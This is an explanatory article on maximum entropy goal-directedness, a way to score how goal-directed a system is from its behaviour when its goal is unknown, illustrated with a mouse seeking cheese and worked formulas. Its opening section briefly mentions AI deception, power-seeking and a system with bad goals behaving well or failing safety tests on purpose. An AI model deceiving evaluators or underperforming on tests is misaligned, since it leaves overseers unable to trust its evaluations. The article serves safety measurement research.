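# Estimating goal-directedness from observed behaviour when the utility function is unknown

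## What does it mean to score goal-directedness without knowing the goal?

A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. A piece of cheese is on the square to its left or right, with equal chance, and the mouse can tell which. It walks to the cheese, and when the cheese is on the other side in the next trial, it walks there instead. How much does this behaviour show that the mouse wants something? Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts in pursuit of a goal. People often judge it by eye in animals, in each other and increasingly in computer programs. A goal-directedness score replaces that judgement with a number calculated from the system's behaviour. Scoring is harder when the observer doesn't know what the goal is.

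*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this mouse to introduce one such score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It also gives an example closer to the worries of AI researchers. Someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but without a clear idea of the direction, they have no specific goal to test.

Safety researchers care about goal-directedness because several of the failures they fear require a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) lists deception, resource acquisition and power-seeking among these failures. All three are means to an end, so a system has no use for them unless it has a goal. Some prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have called for AI systems that are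 explicitly not agents, and anyone who built one would want a way to check that it was not an agent. In most of these cases the developer does not know the goal, so a test that needs the goal as an input is little help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with bad goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, whenever that serves those goals. This gives researchers a reason to want a goal-directedness score, but it also limits how far they can trust one based on behaviour alone.

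### Which goal, how well, and how far

An observer can ask at least three things about the mouse, and the answers come apart.

An observer who wants to know which goal a system has can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer the goal that best accounts for a record of behaviour. A standard IRL method returns a best guess for any record, even that of a mouse wandering at random. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that inferring a system's intentions leaves open whether to treat it as an agent. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas attributing to the stone a desire to reach the ground does not.

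She can also ask how well the mouse does at getting cheese. This is performance, and it mixes effort with ability. Suppose that the mouse has a poor nose, which points it to the correct side on only 80% of trials. If it follows its nose every time it will still miss one piece of cheese in five. Everitt and colleagues built a score to separate the two. They take the agent's average return, subtract what random action would earn, and divide by the same difference for an agent that makes full use of its capabilities:

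$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{best return given its capabilities} - \text{random return}}$$

If cheese counts as +1 and no cheese as −1, random movement averages 0, and the best possible average with this nose is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The mouse that always follows its nose scores 0.6/0.6 = 1, so it counts as fully goal-directed despite its misses. A mouse with the same nose that eats on only 65% of trials averages 0.3 and scores one half. To calculate these scores, the observer must already know both the mouse's goal and its capabilities. Performance can also overstate goal-directedness. If there is cheese on both sides, a mouse that chooses by coin flip eats every time.

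Finally, she can ask how far the mouse is pursuing any goal at all. She considers many candidate goals and measures how much better the best one predicts the mouse's behaviour than the assumption that the mouse has no goal. A mouse that reliably runs away from cheese scores as high on this measure as one that always eats it, even though it is as bad as a mouse can be at getting cheese.

Everitt and colleagues object that earlier measures, including MEG, ignore differences in capability. They are partly right. If the observer knows only where the cheese was, the mouse with the poor nose looks partly random and scores lower than the mouse with the keen nose, even if both try equally hard. The gap closes if the observer also knows what each mouse smelled on each trial and judges its moves against that, but observers seldom have such a record. Arghal and colleagues call capability a confounder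 for behavioural measures in general, because a system that consistently fails may be unable to succeed or may not be trying.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Most of this work takes its idea of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out the outcome from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore the make-up and assume that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how nearly everyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants based on its beliefs.

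Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this third way. An obvious objection, which he raised himself, is that everything passes this test. His example was the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett replies that attributing these attitudes to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything, because everybody already knew it would not move and he had chosen the desire to fit.

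The mouse is different, for a reason the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He argues that it is not credible that a purely physiological account will find something common to all those episodes and to nothing else. The description "it is after food" does unify them. An observer who has seen the mouse go both left and right for cheese can predict what it will do when someone puts a barrier in the way. She could not predict this from a list of its past muscle movements.

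The intentional stance helps a little in some cases between the lectern and the mouse. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They contrast it with the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game go. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. The stance has limits even with people. In Dennett's example, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact trades from his desires, though one may be very confident that he will not buy utilities today.

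If ascribing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict the system's behaviour, then goal-directedness comes in degrees that one might be able to measure. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for AI safety readers, concludes that people should stop arguing over whether future systems will "be agents" and argue instead over how much sense it makes to view a given system as one. Dennett held that adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

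### The vocabulary, with the mouse as the example

To calculate how much a goal helps predict the mouse's behaviour, we need a model of its world. The usual one is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the mouse, a state consists of its position and the cheese's position, and the actions are left and right. The *environment dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. On a dry floor, "left" moves the mouse one square left with probability 1, but on a slippery floor it might slide two squares one time in ten. In the grid worlds that Arghal and colleagues use, the dynamics also keep an agent in place when it tries to walk into a wall.

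A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of a system's states and actions. For example, the cheese is on the left, the mouse is in the middle, and the mouse goes left. A *policy* is the rule that produces the actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer usually sees trajectories and has to estimate the policy from them. If the mouse walked to the cheese on 80 trials out of 100, a reasonable estimate is that its policy gives that action a probability of 0.8.

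A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and a hypothesis about the mouse's goal is a claim that the mouse is trying to make this number large. The simplest candidate is the one above, which assigns +1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese. Researchers call the function a reward function when it assigns a number to each step of a trajectory.

The *log-probability* of an action is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave it, and it serves as a score for the prediction. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 for an action predicted with certainty, −0.22 for one predicted at 0.8, −0.69 at 0.5 and −1.61 at 0.2, so a confident wrong prediction scores very low. The scores for successive actions can be added together. *Entropy* measures how random a policy is. It is the average log-probability of the policy's actions with the sign reversed, using the policy's own probabilities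 as the predictions. A mouse that flips a coin has an entropy of 0.69 per move, one that walks to the cheese with probability 0.8 has 0.50, and one that always walks to the cheese has 0. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, also has an entropy of 0, so predictable behaviour is not necessarily purposeful.

### From a goal to a prediction

A goal by itself predicts nothing until someone adds an assumption about how well the system pursues it. Assuming perfection is too strict, because a single wrong turn would then refute the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues use a *soft-optimal policy*, which favours actions of higher value without always taking the best one. For a single decision it has the form known as a softmax:

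$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

Here $s$ is what the mouse observes, $d$ is an action, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of that action given that observation. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.

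With cheese worth +1 and no cheese −1, the probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so the probability is 0.5 and the mouse ignores the cheese. At β = log 2, about 0.69, the exponentials are 2 and ½, so the probability is 2/2.5 = 0.8. As β goes to infinity, the probability goes to 1. Negative values describe a mouse that avoids cheese, and β = −log 2 gives a probability of 0.2. An observer who sees the mouse approach the cheese on 80% of trials can infer that β = log 2 predicts its behaviour best.

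Besides being convenient, the softmax policy is the most random of all policies with the same expected utility, so it leaves out any pattern that the goal does not imply. A mouse that always finds the cheese on the left, but only 60% of the time on the right, also eats on 80% of trials and has the same expected utility of 0.6. Its average entropy is lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.50 for the softmax mouse, because it has a bias to the left that there is no reason to expect from the hypothesis "it wants cheese".

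It also treats every mistake as noise, but real mistakes often aren't random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stress in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated errors of the same kind throw off an inference that assumes noisy rationality. For example, a hungry mouse that cannot perceive anything on its right might always turn left. If it eats half the time, as it would by turning at random, the best-fitting β for cheese is 0, which wrongly suggests that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

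### Every behaviour maximises something

The central difficulty is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one by setting the reward to 1 whenever the system takes the action its policy selects in that state, and to 0 otherwise. A planner that always takes the action with the highest reward will reproduce the policy exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but the construction works for any system. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discussing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes a creature that just twitches on the ground and whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. Dennett's lectern example makes the same point about an inanimate object. A utility function that is zero everywhere also makes every policy optimal, since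 no action is better than any other.

Any behaviour maximises some goal, so checking whether such a goal exists is a useless test. If a score allowed any utility function, every system whose actions are not random would get the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues accept that under their own measure, given a rich enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They add that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore tell an observer little. Every workable method has to restrict the utility functions it considers or penalise some of them.

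Restricting which utility functions are allowed can make goal-directedness a claim that evidence can count against. Suppose the mouse is in a longer row, can stay still, and has a utility function that depends only on which square it occupies. If it paces endlessly between two neighbouring squares, A and B, this can be the uniquely best policy only if B is worth more than A. Otherwise, the mouse would do at least as well by staying on A. But when the mouse is on B, the same reasoning requires A to be worth more than B. No utility function over squares satisfies both requirements, so the pacing mouse cannot get full marks.

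Penalising complex utility functions looks more flexible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails to rule out contrived ones when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Written as a table, the made-to-measure utility function needs an entry for every state, which means a thousand entries in a maze of a thousand squares, while "wants the cheese" is brief. But if the mouse really does plan its way to the cheese, a short program can replace the table by planning a route to the cheese and giving a reward of 1 for whatever action comes out. This makes the contrived function about as short as the explanation that the mouse wants the cheese. The description of a mouse that hates cheese and always picks its own worst option is hardly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about the goal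 or the planning that observation cannot supply.

MacDermott and colleagues restrict which utility functions the observer hypothesises. The observer names *target variables*, the features of the world over which these functions are defined, and leaves out the system's own actions. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only possible goals are getting the cheese, not getting it, or neither in particular. The result can depend on the choice of target. The mouse that always turns left scores zero when the target is cheese and the maximum when the target is the square it ends up on, so a researcher who had thought only of cheese would find no sign of a goal.

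## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness turn behaviour into a number?

Once the observer has chosen her target variables, she can use MEG to score the mouse. She models the mouse and its surroundings as a causal network and marks the mouse's move as a decision. Then she predicts how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave at every possible level of success, and finds the level whose prediction best fits the real mouse. The score is the accuracy of that prediction minus the accuracy of random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues presented the method in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, with one version for a known goal and another for an unknown goal.

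### Marking the decision and the goal

A *causal Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The mouse example has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the cheese's position to the move because the mouse can tell where the cheese is. The position and the move each have an arrow to the outcome.

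Because the arrows are causal, the observer can replace the table for the mouse's move, keep the other tables unchanged, and calculate what would happen if the mouse behaved differently. Correlations alone would not justify this calculation. She needs it because, to predict a move from a goal, she must compare the move's consequences with those of the moves the mouse did not make.

So far the move is a random event, like the placing of the cheese. To test whether the mouse is after cheese, the observer turns the network into a *causal influence diagram*, which divides the variables into decisions, chance variables and utilities. She marks the move as a decision and adds a utility variable with an arrow from the outcome, worth +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. (If a diagram has several utility variables, the utility function is their sum.) The diagram has no table for the decision, so she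 supplies a policy, either the mouse's own or an invented one. Any such policy has an expected utility.

MacDermott and colleagues treat this utility variable as a hypothesised mental state, not something the observer has found inside the mouse. The observer adds it to the model to see how well it predicts the mouse's behaviour.

### The most random policy at each level of success

A mouse can want cheese and still be bad at getting it, so the observer needs a prediction for every level of competence. She first lists the *attainable* expected utilities, meaning those that at least one policy achieves. For the mouse they run from −1, if it never eats, to +1, if it always does. For each of these values she takes the policy with the highest causal entropy among all the policies that achieve it. Together these make up the *maximum entropy policy set*:

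$$\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}} = \bigcup_{u \,\in\, \text{att}(U)} \; \underset{\pi \,:\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = u}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; H_\pi(\mathbf{D} \,\|\, \mathbf{Pa_D})$$

Here att(U) is the list of attainable values, **D** the decisions, **Pa_D** their parents (what the agent can observe when it decides), and H the causal entropy. For the mouse, the set consists of the softmax policies for every β from minus infinity to infinity. Under the policy with an expected utility of 0.6, the mouse approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on.

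The usual reason for choosing the most random policy is that it adds the fewest assumptions to the hypothesis. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, discuss a more concrete reason, which is that this policy is the prediction with the best worst-case score. Imagine a forecaster who knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. She must state probabilities for its moves, and her score is the average log-probability of what it does. If she gives 0.8 to the cheese on both sides, she will average −0.50 for every mouse with that expected utility. Suppose she instead predicts that the mouse always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right. If the real mouse has the opposite bias, it will sometimes make a move to which she gave a probability of zero, and her score will be minus infinity.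 Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should follow the maximum entropy principle, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the maximum entropy principle to agents that make several decisions in a row. They measure the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen so far, since a mouse on a slippery floor can't know whether its next step will end in a slide. They also proved that the best-worst-case guarantee still holds when information arrives step by step.

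The ordinary entropy of whole trajectories would be a poor substitute for causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it also includes the randomness of the environment. A mouse that maximised it would prefer slippery squares because their outcomes are unpredictable, so the observer would predict risk-taking that has nothing to do with cheese.

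### The score

The observer now looks for the member of the set that best predicts the real mouse:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in\, \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the mouse's actual policy, π′ is the model policy, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at a decision. The expectation is over the mouse's actual behaviour, so the first term measures how accurately π′ predicts that behaviour. The second term measures the accuracy of a prediction that gives every option the same probability. An observer who has recorded trajectories but doesn't know π can average over those trajectories instead of computing the expectation.

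The mouse approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model, with β = log 2, predicts the same probability, so its accuracy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69 on every trial, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

Other values of β give lower accuracy. At β = log 3, the model assigns the approach a probability of 0.9, so the mouse's mistakes incur a large penalty and the accuracy falls to −0.54. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the accuracy keeps rising with β and approaches 0 as β goes to infinity, which gives a MEG of 0.69.

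MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so evidence from separate trials adds up. If the mouse eats on 16 of 20 trials, that record is about 47 times as likely under the cheese model as under coin flipping. If it eats on all 20, the ratio exceeds a million. But the score compares the cheese model only with coin flipping, so a high score doesn't rule out a reflex that happens to take the mouse to the cheese.

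### Why the units of utility must not matter

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced for working out what a demonstrator wants. Their method starts with a list of features of behaviour, such as the amount of cheese eaten and the distance walked. It finds the most random policy whose expected total for each feature matches the demonstrator's. For a single decision this policy has the form

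$$\pi^{\text{MCE}}(d \mid s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i w_i f_i \;\Big|\; d, s\Big]\Big)$$

where the *f*'s are the features and the *w*'s are weights, which the method interprets as the demonstrator's utility function.

Allowing for noise made the method robust to imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step attempts to hover as demonstrations. A rival method was designed to find a cost function that these flights would minimise. It performed poorly because no cost function had an optimal flight with the same features as the noisy ones. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, on the original measure of cost.

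The measured accuracy would depend on the units of utility if an observer with a goal in mind replaced the weighted sum with her own utility function and checked how well the resulting policy predicts the mouse, because this formula has no β. With cheese worth +1 and no cheese −1, the policy gives the approach a probability of 0.88, and the mouse that always eats gets an accuracy of −0.13. With +2 and −2, the probability is 0.98 and the accuracy is −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed even though both utility functions express the same preference for cheese. For the mouse that eats on 80% of trials, the same change of units lowers the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing.

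MEG avoids the problem because the observer refits β for each utility function. When she doubles the utilities, the best β halves, from 0.69 to 0.35. The product of β and the utilities stays the same, so the model policy and the score of 0.19 don't change.

IRL normally avoids this problem because it fits the weights to the behaviour, and the fitted weights include the scale. But its matching argument covers only utilities that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Gleave and Toyer note that people also use the method with non-linear reward functions, which seems to work well in practice but no longer has the same justification. MEG matches only the expected utility, so its justification holds for any utility function the observer wants to test.

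### When the observer does not know the goal

For an unknown goal, the observer supplies a whole class of utility functions instead of one. MacDermott and colleagues call the result a *parametric-utility* causal influence diagram. It is a collection of diagrams that differ only in the tables of their utility variables. The class might contain every function that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Unknown-utility MEG is the highest score that any member of the class achieves:

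$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U^\Theta}(\pi) = \max_{U \in\, U^\Theta} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

The observer can also name the target variables and use the class of all utility functions over them. If her only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, she has three cases to check, because rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. For the mouse that eats on 80% of trials, indifference to cheese scores 0 and a preference for or against it scores 0.19, so its unknown-utility MEG is 0.19. Adding utility functions to a class can raise the score but never lower it, because the maximum is over a larger set.

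The agent must be able to affect at least one target, but not necessarily the others. Suppose someone has trained the mouse to fetch the cheese when a lamp is green and to walk away from it when the lamp is red, and the two colours are equally common. This mouse gets the cheese half the time, as it would if it chose at random, so it scores zero if the cheese is the only target. If the observer adds the lamp to the targets, the class includes a utility function that values cheese under a green light and its absence under a red one, and the mouse scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that take an instruction as part of their input. An observer who leaves the instruction out of the targets can't fully measure how goal-directed such a system is.

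### Wanting and avoiding

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number and adding any constant leaves MEG unchanged. This is because policies with equal expected utility before the change still have equal expected utility after it. The most random policy at each level of expected utility therefore stays the same, and so does the whole maximum entropy policy set.

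The multiplier can be negative, so avoiding cheese counts as much as seeking it. A mouse that avoids cheese on 80% of trials also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, and one that always avoids it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is accidental, and missing the cheese on every trial is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time.

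They offer a signed variant for readers who would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. It multiplies the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random choice, so the mouse that avoids cheese on 80% of trials gets −0.19. Everitt and colleagues' later capability-based score is also negative for worse-than-random performance. The sign matters only if the observer has a particular goal in mind. If she considers every utility function over the targets, she also considers the opposite of each one, so the highest signed score equals the highest unsigned score.

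### The range of the score

MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all the decisions. The upper bound is log 2, or 0.69, for one choice between left and right, and 10 × log 4, or about 13.9, for ten moves in any of four directions. A longer task gives the mouse more chances to show what it wants, so a raw score of 2 could be high for one environment and low for another.

The ceiling exists because the logarithm of a probability cannot be above zero. The floor exists because random choice is always in the maximum entropy policy set, so the best prediction in the set can't be worse than random guessing. The original proof of the floor was different, and a reader pointed out online that it was wrong because log-probabilities have no lower limit. The MEG team conceded the mistake and replaced the proof with the current one.

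A policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The same reader objected that this result depends heavily on uniqueness, since there are often several optimal policies. The reply was that the score should be lower then, because one of many optimal policies is more likely to have arisen by chance.

A mouse that always takes the first of three doors illustrates the reply. The maximum score with three options is log 3, or 1.10, and the mouse reaches it if there is cheese behind the first door only. If there is equally good cheese behind the first and second doors, even the sharpest cheese model must split its prediction evenly between them, so the score is log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41. If there is equally good cheese behind all three, the score is zero. The mouse takes the same door and gets cheese in every case. The reply seems right to me as a matter of evidence,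 insofar as the cases differ only in how much of the mouse's behaviour the cheese explains.

The score is also zero for goals about anything the agent cannot influence. Suppose the mouse can see the sky through a window, and turns left when it rains and right when it is dry. Its moves correlate perfectly with the weather but don't change it, so every policy has the same expected utility for any goal about the weather. The maximum entropy policy set therefore contains only the most random policy, coin flipping, and the best prediction of the mouse's moves is no better than random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any utility function that does not depend on something downstream of the agent's decisions.

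### Means that look like ends

An agent that wants something usually has a reason to control whatever leads to it. For example, a mouse that wants cheese has to control which square it ends up on, but it may not appear to prefer any particular square. The mouse that always eats goes left half the time and right half the time, just like a mouse that flips a coin. It therefore scores zero when the only target is its final square and 0.69 when the target is the cheese.

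In some cases, though, a means is bound to look like an end. Suppose a mouse has a 90% chance of being well fed tomorrow if it gets cheese today and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and that today's move is connected to tomorrow's condition only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must score at least as high for cheese today as for being well fed tomorrow.

The proof constructs a stand-in for the distant goal. If being well fed tomorrow is worth 1 and being hungry is worth 0, let cheese today be worth 0.9 and no cheese 0.3. Every policy then has the same expected utility under the two goals, so they lead to the same maximum entropy policies and the same predictions. In general, with S for the intermediate variables and T for the distant target, the stand-in is

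$$U^S(s) = \sum_t P(T = t \mid S = s)\; U^T(t)$$

Every utility function over the distant target has a stand-in of this kind. The class of all utility functions over the intermediate variables contains all the stand-ins and possibly others, so its maximum is at least as high:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(\mathbf{D}) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(\mathbf{D})$$

The theorem requires the intermediate variables to block every path in the diagram between the decisions and the distant target, a condition known as *d-separation*. This includes paths through a common cause, so the theorem doesn't apply to the mouse's final square. The position of the cheese affects both where the mouse goes and whether it eats, and this path bypasses the square. The stand-in fails for the same reason, because a mouse on the left square has cheese with probability 1 if it follows its nose and ½ if it flips a coin, so no fixed value for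 the square is correct for both policies.

MacDermott and colleagues call these intermediate goals *pseudo-terminal*, because they are indistinguishable from goals that the agent has for their own sake. The theorem helps an observer who can't watch for long. If a system is pursuing something next week, and every path from its decisions to that outcome passes through tomorrow's variables, she can find the evidence tomorrow. But she can't tell from the score whether the system wants anything beyond tomorrow's outcome.

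### Equal returns, equal scores

In an MDP, known-utility MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. This follows from the form of the model policies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP there is exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that it is soft-optimal. When there are several steps, a soft-optimal policy must take the future into account. It does so with two quantities:

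$$Q_t(s, d) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid s, d\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_d \exp\big(\beta\, Q_t(s, d)\big)$$

Q is the value of an action, which is the utility at this step plus the value of the next state. V is the value of a state, which is a smoothed maximum of the values of its actions (or a smoothed minimum, if β is negative). Under the model, an action has log-probability β(Q − V).

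Now add up these log-probabilities over a whole run. The value of each later state comes in twice, once with a plus sign as part of the previous action's Q, and once with a minus sign when the mouse reaches that state. On average the two cancel, provided that the mouse moves through the same environment that the model assumes. Gleave and Toyer carry out this calculation for IRL. What remains is the utility the mouse collects and the value of the state it started in:

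$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\beta(D_t \mid S_t)\Big] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[V_1(S_1)]$$

The mouse's policy affects the right-hand side only through its expected utility, because the starting value depends only on the environment, the goal and β. MEG is the maximum of this expression over β, plus a constant for random guessing, so it also depends on the policy only through expected utility. For the mouse that eats on 80% of trials, the first term is 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the second is log 2.5 = 0.92, which gives −0.50 as before. Grünwald and Dawid describe the equivalent fact for a single prediction, that the maximum entropy distribution has the same expected log-probability score under every distribution with the required average.

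Very different mice can therefore get the same score:

| Mouse | Expected utility | Entropy of its moves | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time on either side | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always goes to it on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Goes to it unless the wall is red (one trial in five), then goes away from it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.19 |
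| Flips a coin | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth mouse scores no higher than the second, whose mistakes are random, even though an observer who knew about the red wall could predict the fourth mouse's every move. MEG measures only how predictable a mouse is from its success at the goal, so other regularities in its behaviour don't affect the score. At the best β, the model policy has the same expected utility as the mouse, and its accuracy is the negative of its entropy. The score is therefore the entropy of random choice minus the entropy of the most random policy that does as well as the mouse.

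The online reader also questioned whether nearly optimal policies score nearly as high as optimal ones, and the formula shows that they do. For a fixed β, the expression is a straight line in the expected utility. The score is the maximum of these lines over β, so it is a convex curve. It is zero at the expected utility of random choice and rises on both sides, most steeply near the ends, so small lapses from optimal behaviour lower the score substantially. A mouse that misses the cheese on one trial in twenty scores 0.49 instead of 0.69.

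An observer who knows the goal, the environment and the mouse's average return could thus calculate known-utility MEG without watching the mouse move. The score improves on the raw return because it accounts for how hard that return was to get. For example, a mouse with cheese on both sides scores zero, because it eats whichever way it goes. But the score contains no information about the mouse's behaviour beyond its average return.

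The fourth mouse's score of 0.19 is fair for the hypothesis that it likes cheese, because that doesn't explain why it retreats from cheese when the wall is red. But the score would be a poor measure of how purposeful the mouse is overall. If the observer adds the colour of the wall to her targets, she can consider a mouse that wants cheese except near red walls, and the score rises to 0.69. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues more broadly that the definition of MEG has conceptual and technical problems.

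The unknown-utility score has a similar blind spot. The observer tries many utility functions, but the policy affects each of the resulting scores only through its expected utility. If the utility of a run is the sum of the values of the states the mouse visits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_t \sum_s P_\pi(S_t = s)\; U_t(s)$$

and the score depends only on how often the mouse is in each state at each step. Two policies with the same visiting frequencies get the same score, whatever actions produced them.

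Suppose a mouse starts on a random square in a ring of four. One mouse always walks clockwise, while another flips a coin before every step to choose its direction. At each step, each mouse is equally likely to be on any of the four squares, so both score zero for every utility function over squares, even though the clockwise mouse's moves are predictable. If every trial instead begins on the same square, the clockwise mouse is on a known square at each step. If the squares' values may change from step to step, some utility function makes its route the only optimal one, and its score rises from zero to the maximum without any change in its policy.

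## What can be estimated from trajectories alone?

The observer who gave the mouse a score of 0.19 already knew that it approaches the cheese on 80% of trials. Usually she would have only recordings. She might have just ten, with no record of what the mouse smelled and no way to tell where its other possible moves would have led. More recordings make up for a small sample, but they don't necessarily supply the missing information.

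### Fitting and scoring on the same recordings

When MacDermott and colleagues average over *n* recorded trajectories instead of using the mouse's policy, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MEG}}_U = \max_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \left( \log \pi_\beta(d^i_t \mid s^i_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D_t)|} \right)$$

where $s^i_t$ and $d^i_t$ are the state and the action at step *t* of trajectory *i*. They describe this estimate as unbiased and consistent. An estimate is *unbiased* if it equals the true value on average over many possible sets of recordings. It is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as recordings accumulate.

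The estimate is consistent, at least when the trajectories are independent, only finitely many different ones are possible, and the observer knows the environment dynamics. But it is biased upward. For any fixed β, the average over trajectories is unbiased, but the observer chooses the β that best fits her recorded trajectories, including their chance variation. On those trajectories, this β scores at least as high as the truly best β, whose expected score is the true MEG.

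The mouse that flips a coin has a true MEG of 0. Suppose the observer records only one trial. β = ∞ predicts the result perfectly if the mouse goes to the cheese, and β = −∞ does if it goes the other way, so the estimate is always 0.69, the maximum score. With two trajectories, the estimate is 0.69 if the mouse goes the same way both times and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.35. The average falls to about 0.05 with ten trajectories and about 0.005 with a hundred. These numbers are calculations from the definition of MEG, not experimental results.

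For the mouse that eats on 80% of trials, the same calculation gives an average estimate of 0.25 over ten trials, compared with a true value of 0.19. The mouse that always eats scores 0.69 in every possible record, so its estimate has no bias.

### Why a flexible class of goals makes this worse

When there are many trajectories, the bias is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of adjustable parameters}}{2 \times \text{number of independent trajectories}}$$

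This is a standard large-sample approximation. It requires the best-fitting parameters to be finite and unique, and the best model to describe the mouse's behaviour accurately. Only parameters that change the predictions count. The value of cheese and β count as one parameter because the predictions depend only on their product.

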